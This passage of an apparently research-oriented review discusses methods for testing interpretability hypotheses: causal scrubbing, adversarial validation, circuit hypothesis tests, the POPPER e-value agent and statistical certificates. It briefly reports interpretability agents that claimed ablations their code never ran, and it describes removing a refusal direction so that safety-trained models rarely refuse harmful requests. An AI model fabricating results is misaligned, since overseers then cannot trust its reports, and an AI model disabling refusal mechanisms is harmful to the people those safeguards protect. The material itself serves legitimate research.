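It is hard to judge whether 72% is a good score. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, and a model that ignored the string and always put the probability of balance at 26% would have a loss of 0.573, or about 87% on the same scale. The full hypothesis therefore scores worse than a constant guess. The constant guess scores so high because the model is very confident, so matching its answers to the wrong strings produces a very high loss, and that loss is the zero point of the scale.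 Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes its guesses, and a scrubbed model can retain useful information while being badly overconfident. Still, in a comment some months later, one author admitted to being confused about what the percentages mean.

Comparisons between scores are easier to interpret. When the researchers gave head 0.0 a completely random input in the test of the second claim, the score fell only from 88% to 84%. The difference suggests that the head matters, but a reader who saw only the 84% would not have guessed that part of the proposed mechanism was missing. An earlier version of the first claim, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal counts, scored 88%. Adding the check for an opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%, but nothing about the original 88% indicated that the hypothesis had left out a feature.

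### Induction heads

The second study concerned a two-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs", with the surname split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". An induction head helps the model predict "ley" by finding what followed "urs" the first time.

An attention head matches its query against the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of the tokens that match. In the simple account of induction, the query comes only from the current token, "urs". The keys come only from a previous-token head in the first layer, which marks "ley" as having followed "urs". The value comes only from the token "ley" itself.

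*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* used a different scale, so its scores aren't comparable with the parenthesis scores. The intact model's loss was 0.160 on texts ending in tokens that induction tends to help predict. When only the induction heads ran on unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79%, and the claim about queries 51%. Tested together, they recovered 35%.

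The researchers then revised the account in four steps:

| Change to the account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Let the first-layer heads contribute, but with attention patterns taken from unrelated text | 62% |
| Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Run the previous-token head, and three heads that attend to repeats of the current token, without any replacements | 91% |
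| Treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token, and restrict the previous-token head again | 86% |

The last step deliberately replaced the 91% version with a lower-scoring one that made more claims about the mechanism. A further refinement marked certain tokens, such as "a" and "to", as places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, and brought the score to 89%.

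The initial 35% was a useful negative result because it showed that the simple account was badly incomplete for these heads. Some of the people who had written about induction heads guessed the score roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

One reader of Redwood Research's post worried that causal scrubbing is too strict about what counts as a circuit. The comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* replies that if a claim about internal structure is true, the model should pass. This reply is convincing for a claim that is meant to be exact. But Redwood Research acknowledges that its own practice is inconsistent, because it permits only exactly equivalent replacements but accepts hypotheses that preserve the behaviour only approximately.

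### What random swaps miss

Causal scrubbing samples from the permitted replacements, whereas a searcher would look for the worst one. The difference matters most for rare failures. Suppose A in the True-or-False network works except on (8, 0, 4), where it wrongly stays off. The network gives the wrong answer on that input, and anyone who tries all 1,000 triples will find the counterexample.

In a scrubbed run, the error appears only if the algorithm computes A on (8, 0, 4) while B is off, which occurs once in 2,500 runs. Each parenthesis experiment used 2,000 runs. In a test of that size, the error would not appear at all about 45% of the time, and a single error would barely change the average. A more common flaw is easy to detect. If A records "the first number is above 3 and the second is not", as in the earlier example, about 14% of scrubbed runs give the wrong answer.

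The procedure also draws replacements only from the dataset it is given. A hypothesis might allow a replacement from any text that has a certain first name at three positions and a certain surname at three others, but the dataset may contain only one such text. Redwood Research notes that this problem goes away if matching inputs can be produced some other way. A searcher that can write new sentences can produce them.

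For the same reason, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the earlier example of the doctors who are all men, "is a doctor" and "is a man" permit the same swaps, so the score is the same whichever feature the hypothesis names. When features are highly but not perfectly correlated, naming the wrong one may lower the score by only a few points, as leaving out the check for an opening parenthesis did.

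Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should preserve the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis may also predict that some other replacement will change the output in a particular way, and interchange interventions can test this. When a reader suggested including such tests, one of the researchers replied that the tests might push the model's activations far outside their usual range and so reject a correct hypothesis.

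Even common failures can disappear in the average. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small hand-built programs with known mechanisms. It worked well on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Among the 24 possible claims about the order, those that got more of the computation wrong had higher losses. But it failed on a program that sums a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number in each list is 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it.

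The program's real error is always 2. When causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from another list, the number stays the same half the time, and the error remains 2. A quarter of the time it changes from 1 to −1, and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter it changes from −1 to 1, and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the error changes on half the runs. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* therefore recommends looking at the loss on individual samples.

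Chan and colleagues used an average because a hypothesis that had to match the model's full range of outputs would also have to explain noise, including the behaviour of a randomly initialised model that does nothing interesting. They add that matching all the outputs would not show that the claims about the model's internals are correct.

### A false hypothesis that improves the score

Chan and colleagues also show how a false hypothesis can make a model look much better than it is. In their guessing game, each input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, with the two modes equally common. The model has to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know".

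| Mode | Correct | Incorrect | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

Each guess has an even chance of being right, so guessing earns an average of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 points in EASY mode and (10 − 20)/2 = −5 in HARD mode. The best policy is to guess in EASY mode and answer "I don't know" in HARD mode. A model that does this averages (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 points.

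The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in EASY mode but gives the correct answer in HARD mode. The interpretation has a single output node, so causal scrubbing can replace any input with another that should lead to the same answer under the hypothesis.

When a HARD input's correct answer is 1, half of its possible replacements are HARD inputs that also have the answer 1, and the model outputs "I don't know" on these. The other half are EASY inputs on which the model guesses 1. The algorithm scores that guess against the original HARD input, where it is correct and earns 10 points. The scrubbed model therefore averages 5 points in HARD mode.

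The scrubbed model does worse in EASY mode. Half of the replacements are HARD inputs, which change the guess to "I don't know" and score 0. The other half preserve the guess and score 0.5 on average, so the mean is 0.25. Overall, the scrubbed model scores (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the real model's 0.25, because the hypothesis makes the choice of replacements depend on the right answers.

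A researcher who required the two averages to match would reject this hypothesis, because 2.625 is far too high. But the excess could cancel out an omission elsewhere. Changing one payoff can also make the averages match exactly. If a correct answer in HARD mode earned 0.5 points instead of 10, the model should still decline to guess, and its average would stay at 0.25. The scrubbed model would average 0.25 in each mode, so the false hypothesis would reproduce the real score. Running the model on a single HARD input would refute the hypothesis.

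### The opponent's move

Chan and colleagues propose adversarial validation to deal with such cases, and credit the idea largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An opponent adds structure to the hypothesis, which forbids some of the swaps it had permitted, and the researchers recompute the score. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. If the original hypothesis is exactly right, the score stays the same, because every swap it permitted already preserved the output.

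In a simple example, three contributions make up the score of a model's answer. An induction head adds 10, another head partly counteracts it by subtracting 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that attributes the whole score to the induction head also predicts 10, because the two omitted contributions cancel. If the opponent adds only the counteracting head to the hypothesis, the prediction drops to 7, which shows that the hypothesis was incomplete. Chan and colleagues expect exact cancellation to be uncommon, but warn that it could happen if researchers keep adding helpful components until the total matches the model's score.

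The opponent's addition is itself a hypothesis, $h_2$, which has to be combined with the original, $h_1$. There are two ways to define the combination, called a join:

- In terms of swaps, $\text{join}(h_1, h_2)$ permits a swap exactly when both $h_1$ and $h_2$ permit it.
- In terms of graphs, researchers first give the two interpretations the same shape, adding steps that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the joined interpretation then holds a pair of values, one from $h_1$ and one from $h_2$.

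The definitions are equivalent, because two inputs have the same pair of values exactly when they agree on both members of the pair.

In the guessing game, the opponent could add the mode, EASY or HARD, to the supposed answer at each node. HARD inputs could then be replaced only by other HARD inputs. The HARD average would drop from 5 to 0, and the EASY average would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. With the original payoffs, the overall score would fall from 2.625 to 0.25, which reveals that the hypothesis had ignored the mode.

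With the altered payoffs, the same addition would leave the overall score at 0.25, because the gain in EASY mode would cancel the loss in HARD mode. The opponent would need a different addition, such as separating the EASY inputs on which the model guesses right from all other inputs, which raises the score to 0.5. Adversarial validation therefore depends on how well the opponent searches, since a hypothesis that survives one obvious addition may fail under another.

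In the parenthesis checker, for example, an early version of the claim about head 2.1 recovered 77% of the loss. The researchers then made the claim more specific, which allowed them to draw the outputs of several earlier components from different strings, and the score surprisingly rose to 84%. Some of the strings contained signs of imbalance that the hypothesis had missed, and mixing parts of different strings diluted those signs. The researchers concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate. An opponent could require all the parts to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also permits, and the score would return to 77%.

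### Why there is no final check

Chan and colleagues had hoped that causal scrubbing could check explanations the way proof assistants such as Lean check mathematical proofs. They now think that probably no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation. They suspect that the task is NP-hard, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. This is a conjecture, but the examples above show that causal scrubbing does not reject every false explanation.

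They therefore treat explanations as defeasible arguments, meaning that further considerations can overturn them. No later argument can make a theorem false once someone has a valid proof of it, but an explanation of a network may fit every test so far and then fail when someone points out a correlation it ignored. The score reflects only the considerations people have raised so far.

Adversarial validation also has an unsolved technical problem. The first step in a hypothesis is to rewrite the network, and the opponent may need a different rewriting. For example, $a(b + c)$ and $ab + ac$ always give the same result, but only the first calculates $b + c$, so a claim about what that sum represents has no corresponding node in the second. Researchers can sometimes combine two rewritings in one graph, but there is no general method, and the join of the two hypotheses is undefined without a shared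 graph. Chan and colleagues call this a pretty bad problem because they rely on rewriting in practice. They report that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

They also leave open how to reward specific explanations over vague ones. One idea is to limit how much each hypothesis may reduce the randomness of the replacements. Without a limit, an author could protect a hypothesis by claiming that everything matters, which would rule out most replacements without explaining anything. Another open question is whether people could understand the explanations this contest would produce, since the opponent has an incentive to add any detail that changes the score, however obscure.

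### Editing a hypothesis and finding a counterexample

In adversarial validation, the opponent attacks a hypothesis by adding a piece of structure it left out, such as "the mode matters", and showing that this changes an average over the dataset. The searcher in this report's scheme instead supplies a particular input or intervention, and the evidence is what the network does in that one case.

The searcher has the advantage when a hypothesis makes a claim about every case. In the guessing game with altered payoffs, the searcher needs one HARD input, while the opponent needs an addition whose effects do not cancel. The searcher can also write inputs that the dataset lacks, such as a sentence about a female doctor. The opponent cannot do this by editing the hypothesis alone.

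The opponent is more useful when a hypothesis is known to be approximate. The full account of the parenthesis checker recovers only 72% of the loss, so some failed swaps are expected and one more proves little. But if adding a detail changes the score a lot, that detail matters across the dataset, and the author can include it in the next version of the hypothesis.

The two approaches could be combined. In terms of swaps, a hypothesis lists which inputs are supposed to be interchangeable at each point in the network. A searcher could look for the pair whose exchange does the most damage, and the opponent could add the difference between those inputs as the next detail. In the guessing game, a damaging pair would be an EASY input and a HARD input, which suggests that the hypothesis is missing the mode.

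Later researchers have mostly taken up causal scrubbing without the adversarial contest. *Causal Abstraction* brings causal scrubbing into its general theory of interventions. Comments on Redwood Research's post mention tests of explanations for small models, including an account of modular arithmetic that held up well. They also mention ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits that was partly inspired by causal scrubbing. In a later review there, one of the post's authors wrote that little work had followed, and attributed this to the effort of implementing the method and to researchers' weak incentive to use a test that makes their explanations look bad. By then, the same author had also come to doubt that faithful explanations of realistic models are feasible at all. Work on the worst-case evaluation of circuits has since brought back an adversary, but one who chooses inputs instead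 of editing the hypothesis.

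## Statistical tests of claims about mechanisms

A causal scrubbing score comes from a limited number of random runs, so it depends partly on chance, which statistical hypothesis testing can account for. The tester starts from a claim called the null hypothesis and calculates a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as the observed data if the null is true. The tester rejects the null if the p-value falls below an error level α chosen beforehand, often 0.05. This level limits the probability of a Type I error, rejecting a true null. Failing to reject a false null is a Type II error, and the test's power is the probability of rejecting a false null. A small experiment can have very little power even when its error level is strict.

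Rejecting a null hypothesis is evidence against it, but failing to reject it may only show that the experiment was too small. The choice of null therefore matters. A researcher can help a circuit pass by collecting less data if the null is "this circuit works as well as the whole model", but doing so makes the circuit more likely to fail if the null is "this circuit is no better than a random one".

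### Strict tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ran tests of both kinds on six benchmark circuits. The Tracr compiler had built two of them into small transformers, so the correct answer was known in advance. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The indirect-object circuit and a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, are in GPT-2 small. An induction circuit and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, come from smaller models.

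Shi and colleagues treat a circuit as a set of connections, or edges, and name three properties of an ideal circuit. Mechanism preservation means the circuit performs the task as well as the model. Mechanism localization means the model can't do the task without the circuit. Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary edges. Each property has a strict test whose null hypothesis is that the property holds, so a circuit passes if the data don't lead to rejecting that hypothesis.

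The equivalence test, for preservation, compares the circuit's score with the model's on each input. If they are equally good, each should win about half the time. The null is

$$\left|P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1$$

This test counts wins without measuring their size, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest would pass.

The independence test for localization removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's scores. The researchers shuffle one set of scores many times and test whether the real pairing shows more dependence than the shuffled ones.

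The minimality test removes one edge at a time and measures how much the circuit's score changes. This change should be compared with the effect of removing an irrelevant edge, but nobody knows which edges are irrelevant. The test therefore adds a random path, assumed to do nothing useful, to the circuit and removes an edge from that path instead. The null hypothesis is that the real edge matters more than at least 90% of these reference edges. The test divides α by the number of edges because testing many edges raises the chance of a false alarm.

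| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr: reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's only pass, on minimality, is doubtful, because the appendix doesn't include it among the circuits that passed and reports that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the reference edges. Of the four trained circuits, the indirect-object circuit came closest to equivalence with the model, but it outscored the model on only 24% of inputs. The induction circuit outscored the model on 3%.

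The failures in this table are stronger evidence than the passes, because a circuit that departs from the ideal can pass if it is tested on too few inputs. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on 30% of the inputs tested, which is outside the permitted range of 40% to 60%. The p-value of the equivalence test is about 0.44 with 10 inputs, so the circuit passes, but about 0.002 with 200 inputs, so it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal.

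In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 for both circuits, but the p-value was 0.669 for the induction circuit and 0.01 for the indirect-object circuit. The induction circuit may have passed for lack of data, although this isn't certain because dependence scores from different tasks aren't strictly comparable. Its pass is therefore weak evidence that it contains everything the model uses. The test also has no tolerance, so with enough inputs, even a trace of leftover information would make a circuit fail.

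### Comparing a circuit with random ones

The flexible tests reverse the null hypothesis. In the sufficiency test, the null is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness to the model. Rejecting this null supports the circuit, so too little data cannot make the circuit pass. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison. At α = 0.05, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass.

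Researchers can make the test harder by drawing larger random circuits, which are more likely to include the parts that matter. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. The indirect-object circuit therefore easily beats random circuits, even though it fails every strict test. These findings are compatible because a circuit can be more faithful than random ones without being perfect, as the strict tests require.

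Shi and colleagues were also able to remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

A second flexible test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside that circuit. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed. The test also gave a strange result on the two GPT-2 tasks, where knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with different key words, but not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that knockout damage alone is not enough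 to judge a circuit.

Random circuits are also a weak comparison for a circuit found through a long search, because a search can find something that looks good by chance. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accounts for this by repeating the whole selection procedure under the null, treating the labels within each pair of examples as exchangeable, so that the null distribution includes the advantage gained from searching. The paper warns that rejecting this null does not show that the selected components are minimal or unique.

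### Evidence that accumulates during a search

Ordinary p-values assume that the tester decides how much data to collect and then looks at it once. An agent searching for counterexamples instead looks at each result before choosing the next experiment, and it can stop at any time. If an agent ran up to 14 independent experiments on true nulls and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, it would falsely reject a null about half the time.

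E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from data, whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. It can be read as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null, at odds that give the gambler no advantage if the null is true. Multiplying the e-values from successive experiments is like betting all the winnings again each time. If the null is true, the probability that the gambler's total ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α, so the tester can check the total after every experiment and stop at any time. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid.

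Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built an AI system on this principle and named it POPPER. One language model agent designs an experiment, and another carries it out by writing and running code. The experiment yields a p-value, which POPPER converts with

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

If the null is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the e-value computed from p averages exactly 1. POPPER multiplies the e-values and rejects the null when the product reaches 1/α. Its experiments used α = 0.1, so the product had to reach 10.

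In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other. The published totals are consistent with κ = 0.5, if the experiment that failed to produce a p-value counts as an e-value of 0.5:

| Experiment | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between the relevant proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
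| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect ZAP70's activity | None | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The product passes 10 at the last step, so POPPER rejects the null. Being able to stop at any time makes the test stricter. With κ = 0.5, a single experiment would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10, whereas an ordinary test at the same level needs only 0.1.

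### POPPER tries to refute the opposite claim

The null hypothesis in this example is that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2. POPPER therefore supports a hypothesis by refuting its negation, although Huang and colleagues present the method as an application of Karl Popper's idea of falsification. An agent that looks for counterexamples instead tries to refute the hypothesis itself.

The choice of null hypothesis determines which mistake the error level α limits. In POPPER, α limits the probability of accepting a false hypothesis. If the hypothesis being tested is itself the null, α limits the probability of rejecting a true one. It then doesn't limit the probability that a false hypothesis survives, which depends on how likely the searcher is to find a counterexample when one exists.

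POPPER's guarantee also depends on three assumptions, which an agent that adapts its experiments can violate. One of them, the implication assumption, is that if the main null is true, the null of every individual experiment is also true. This is easy to get wrong because two genes can be active in the same tissues even if neither regulates the other. The correlation in the second experiment could therefore be real even if ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, and rejecting "no correlation" would then count as evidence for a false hypothesis.

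In POPPER, Huang and colleagues use another language model to screen out irrelevant experiments. They measured the error rate on data with shuffled columns, so that every null hypothesis was true. With screening, POPPER wrongly rejected 8% to 10% of the nulls on three benchmarks, close to the intended 10%. Without it, the rate rose to 34% and 30% on the two gene benchmarks. The screening model was somewhat more lenient than human raters, approving 85% of a sample of proposed experiments compared with their 77%.

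The sequential-information assumption requires each e-value to be valid given everything the agents have already seen. An agent violates this assumption if it looks through the data for a striking pattern and then "tests" for that pattern. To prevent this, POPPER lets its design agent see the names of rows and columns but not the data. The assumption also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data, which is hard to guarantee for language models that were trained on much of the scientific literature. The shuffled data can't reveal this problem, because shuffling destroys the patterns a model might have memorized. For claims about a network, researchers can reduce the risk by generating new prompts after the agent has chosen its test.

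Under the optional-stopping assumption, the decision to stop may depend only on data from experiments already done. An agent would violate this by looking at the next dataset, seeing that the result would lower the product, and stopping before including it. Leaving unfavorable experiments out of the product or making up a p-value would also invalidate the guarantee. Made-up p-values are a realistic concern, since some of the interpretability agents that Chenhao Tan's group examined reported ablations that their code never ran.

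The result also depends on the language model. POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 wrongly rejected 78% of true nulls on one gene benchmark, although the formula and threshold were the same. Misread p-values caused 36% of the failures in POPPER's runs, more than any other problem, and experiments that broke the implication assumption caused another 17%. The mathematics cannot correct for such mistakes, though models newer than those tested may make fewer of them.

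When the agents mostly met the assumptions, the method worked well. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, POPPER confirmed 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, confirmed more of them but wrongly rejected 17% to 31% of true null hypotheses. Nine human experts did about as well as POPPER on one benchmark but took almost ten times as long. Fa and Culjak cite the system as proof that AI agents can be directed to test claims, but note that this version works only with fixed databases.

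POPPER also tests only one hypothesis at a time. An agent that tests hundreds of hypotheses will produce some false alarms even at a strict error level. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses e-values to limit the expected share of reported findings that are false.

### Measuring an average while looking for failures

A search that concentrates on failures gives a biased average. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to correct the bias when the probability of choosing each intervention is known.

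Suppose 1% of the swaps in scope fail. The searcher picks 70% of its swaps at random from all those in scope and the other 30% from the failing ones. Failures then make up 0.7 × 1% + 30% = 30.7% of its sample. To correct for this, the analysis weights each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the searcher's. A failing swap gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, and the weighted failure rate is 1% again. Because some of the choices are always random, no weight can be very large.

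Asiaee combines these weights with confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks them. This allows researchers to search for failures and estimate how common they are in a single experiment. But the method requires the searcher to sample interventions from a stated distribution. If an agent invents a new intervention by reasoning about the network, the probability of that choice is unknown, so the result can serve as a counterexample but can't be included in the estimate of how common failures are.

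On the indirect-object task, Asiaee used 102 random samples to establish that a 13-head version of the circuit recovered at least 90% of the model's behaviour on average. Raising the threshold to 95% took 357 samples. But three name mover heads alone reached the 90% threshold after 110 samples, so this measure barely distinguishes a small part of the circuit from a much fuller account. Asiaee stresses that the method certifies the value of a measure but cannot show that the measure captures the mechanism.

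Test results also depend on the stated distribution of interventions. One simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each of its units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on 69% when that chance was 50%. Focusing on likely failures was useful for finding them, but it roughly doubled the number of samples needed to certify a simplified network that was already very accurate.

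### The minimum cost of a certificate

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many experiments any method would need. They study certificates, which are stopping rules that assert a claim about a mechanism. A certificate at level α asserts a false claim with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is and however long the experiment lasts.

The cost depends on how easily experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from one that would make the claim false. Write $\theta$ for the real mechanism, $\theta'$ for a mechanism that makes the claim false, and $P^a_\theta$ for the probabilities of the possible outcomes of experiment $a$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence one trial gives on average for $\theta$ over $\theta'$. If the researcher devotes a share $w_a$ of the trials to experiment $a$, the information distance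 is

$$D^* = \max_{w}\; \inf_{\theta'}\; \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta \,\|\, P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

This is the evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, under the best possible mix of experiments. He and colleagues prove that if $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

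trials, where log is the natural logarithm. The proof compares two worlds. The certificate has to assert the claim in the real one but may do so with probability at most α in the false one. Telling the worlds apart this reliably takes log(1/α) units of evidence, and each trial supplies at most $D^*$ on average against the hardest alternative. As α becomes very small, an adaptive experiment can approach this minimum without knowing the mechanism beforehand.

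For example, suppose the claim is that a hypothesis fails on less than 1% of the prompts in scope, and in fact it never fails. The hardest alternative to rule out is a network where it fails on exactly 1%. The hypothesis succeeds on each prompt with probability 1 in the real network and 0.99 in the alternative, so $D^*$ = −log 0.99, or about 0.01. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, and the minimum is 3/0.01, or about 300 interventions. A direct calculation gives the same result, since a hypothesis that fails on 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of succeeding on about 300 in a row.

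In practice, certifying a claim takes more interventions than the minimum. In a small recurrent network, He and colleagues tested the claim that some set of at most three units transmits the answer more than 90% of the time. The best set had a success rate of 94%, which again gives a $D^*$ of about 0.01 and a minimum of 293 interventions. Their certificate needed a median of 1,280, partly because it had to find the right set among 42 candidates. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. When the best set's success rate was 92%, the minimum rose to about 1,260 and the actual number to about 5,800.

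### When more data cannot help

$D^*$ is zero when some mechanism that makes the claim false would produce the same results as the actual mechanism in every permitted experiment. In that case, the probability of issuing a certificate at level α for the claim is at most α, even if the claim is true and regardless of the amount of data.

He and colleagues built two networks. One has four units that feed back into each other, and the other is a simple chain in which signals travel only forwards. At one delay between input and output, both networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities, so no number of input–output tests at that delay can show which network is which. But recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

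The same is true of the earlier translation example, in which every doctor in the data is a man. In such cases the searcher needs a different kind of experiment, because repeating the old one is useless.

$D^*$ can also be zero when the false mechanisms come arbitrarily close to the true one. Suppose the claim is that a network *never* fails on a set of prompts too large to list. The claim is false if the network fails on one prompt in a million, one in a billion, or at any lower nonzero rate. Random sampling therefore cannot certify the claim, even if it is true, but it can certify that failures are rarer than some stated rate, as in the example with 300 prompts.

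### Auditing circuits in language models

He and colleagues then tested claims of the form "at most *k* heads suffice" on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect-object identification, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each test was an interchange intervention on a small set of heads at the last token, using two prompts with different answers. It succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. A set "sufficed" if more than a stated share of its tests succeeded, such as 90%.

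For each task, an automated search proposed promising sets of heads, and a pilot experiment estimated their success rates. The researchers then recorded the claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions before running the certificate on new prompts. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range. The median number of interventions was three times the theoretical minimum. On further prompts, every certified set again exceeded its threshold.

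The three claims they could not certify all had a threshold of 98%. The best sets succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time, too close to the threshold to settle the claims with 200,000 interventions.

The researchers chose claims that the pilot had already suggested were true, about sets of heads that people had not proposed in advance. The high success rate therefore does not mean that most hypotheses about circuits are true. The audits show that the method can confirm claims already supported by a pilot, using a predictable amount of resources. The 5% error level applies to each claim separately, so the probability of at least one error among the 220 could be much higher.

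He and colleagues compared certificates with the common practice of trying every candidate set on one batch of prompts and reporting the best result. They used GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture, for which they had already measured every candidate's success rate on a fixed set of 2,048 prompt pairs. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's real success rate, so the claim was false. The common practice produced the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 audits.

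Choosing the best of many noisy results causes much of this problem, because the best result is often partly due to luck. The errors matter when a hypothesis has an exact threshold and someone has to decide whether it failed, even though a set that works 90.5% of the time is nearly as good as one that works 91% of the time.

The same method worked for a claim about safety training. Models seem to rely on one direction in the residual stream to refuse harmful requests. In the five models that refused most such requests, He and colleagues needed only 120 to 200 interventions to certify that, with some direction removed, the model refuses less than 10% of them. Of 572 harmful requests, these models refused 65% to 91% before the removal and at most 1.4% after it.

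### One witness or every pair

One working set of heads is enough to establish the claim that at most *k* heads suffice. The search can find that set by any method, including intuition or an AI agent's guesses, because the certificate counts only evidence from new prompts drawn after the search proposes the set. Some of the claims covered as many as 10²⁶ possible sets, but this number had almost no effect on how much testing was needed. The amount of testing depended mainly on how far the best set's success rate was from the threshold, and only slightly on how early the search proposed that set.

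Certifying that no smaller set suffices takes many more interventions, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 700 to 2,600 interventions. Ruling out all the pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000, for models with 56,280 to 165,600 pairs. About two interventions per pair were enough because most pairs failed immediately, and a pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row with probability at most 1%.

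Testing so many pairs doesn't require a stricter error level for each, because the certificate can be false only if a test rules out a pair that works, and the probability of ruling out any particular working pair is at most α. The circuit tests of Shi and colleagues do need a correction, since a false alarm about any one edge is enough to reject a minimal circuit.

By combining the two kinds of certificate, He and colleagues found the exact size of the smallest sufficient set in 6 of the 16 model-task combinations. Three Qwen2.5 models named capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models.

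A witness can also serve as a counterexample. Suppose someone claims that no three heads suffice for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, at the 90% threshold. In the earlier experiments on that model, heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 succeeded 90.5% of the time, which refutes the claim. All three are S-inhibition heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Because 90.5% is so close to the threshold, certifying this took a median of about 94,000 interventions. In another model with the same architecture, the best pair succeeded 97.5% of the time, and certifying that two heads suffice took only 391 interventions. Checking a counterexample is therefore quick when it consists of one failed run or a rate far from the threshold, but it can take many interventions when the rate barely crosses the threshold.

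## How AI systems search for inputs that refute a hypothesis

The certificates of He and colleagues are valid no matter how the searcher finds a candidate, but the searcher still has to find one. This section covers searches over inputs, which raise different problems from searches over activations and components.

The counterexamples a search can find depend on what guides it. The simplest method is to draw inputs at random and examine the worst results. Another is to change a text step by step to increase a number, such as a feature's activation. In more recent systems, a language model is given the hypothesis and writes inputs intended to refute it.

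### Random inputs and their worst results

In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, tested the published circuits for the indirect-object, greater-than and docstring tasks. Earlier tests had mostly averaged over inputs, but they looked for the inputs on which each circuit differs most from the full model. For each task they drew 1,000 sentences and 1,000 patch inputs, which supply the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. Combining them gave a million pairs. They scored each pair by the KL divergence

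$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

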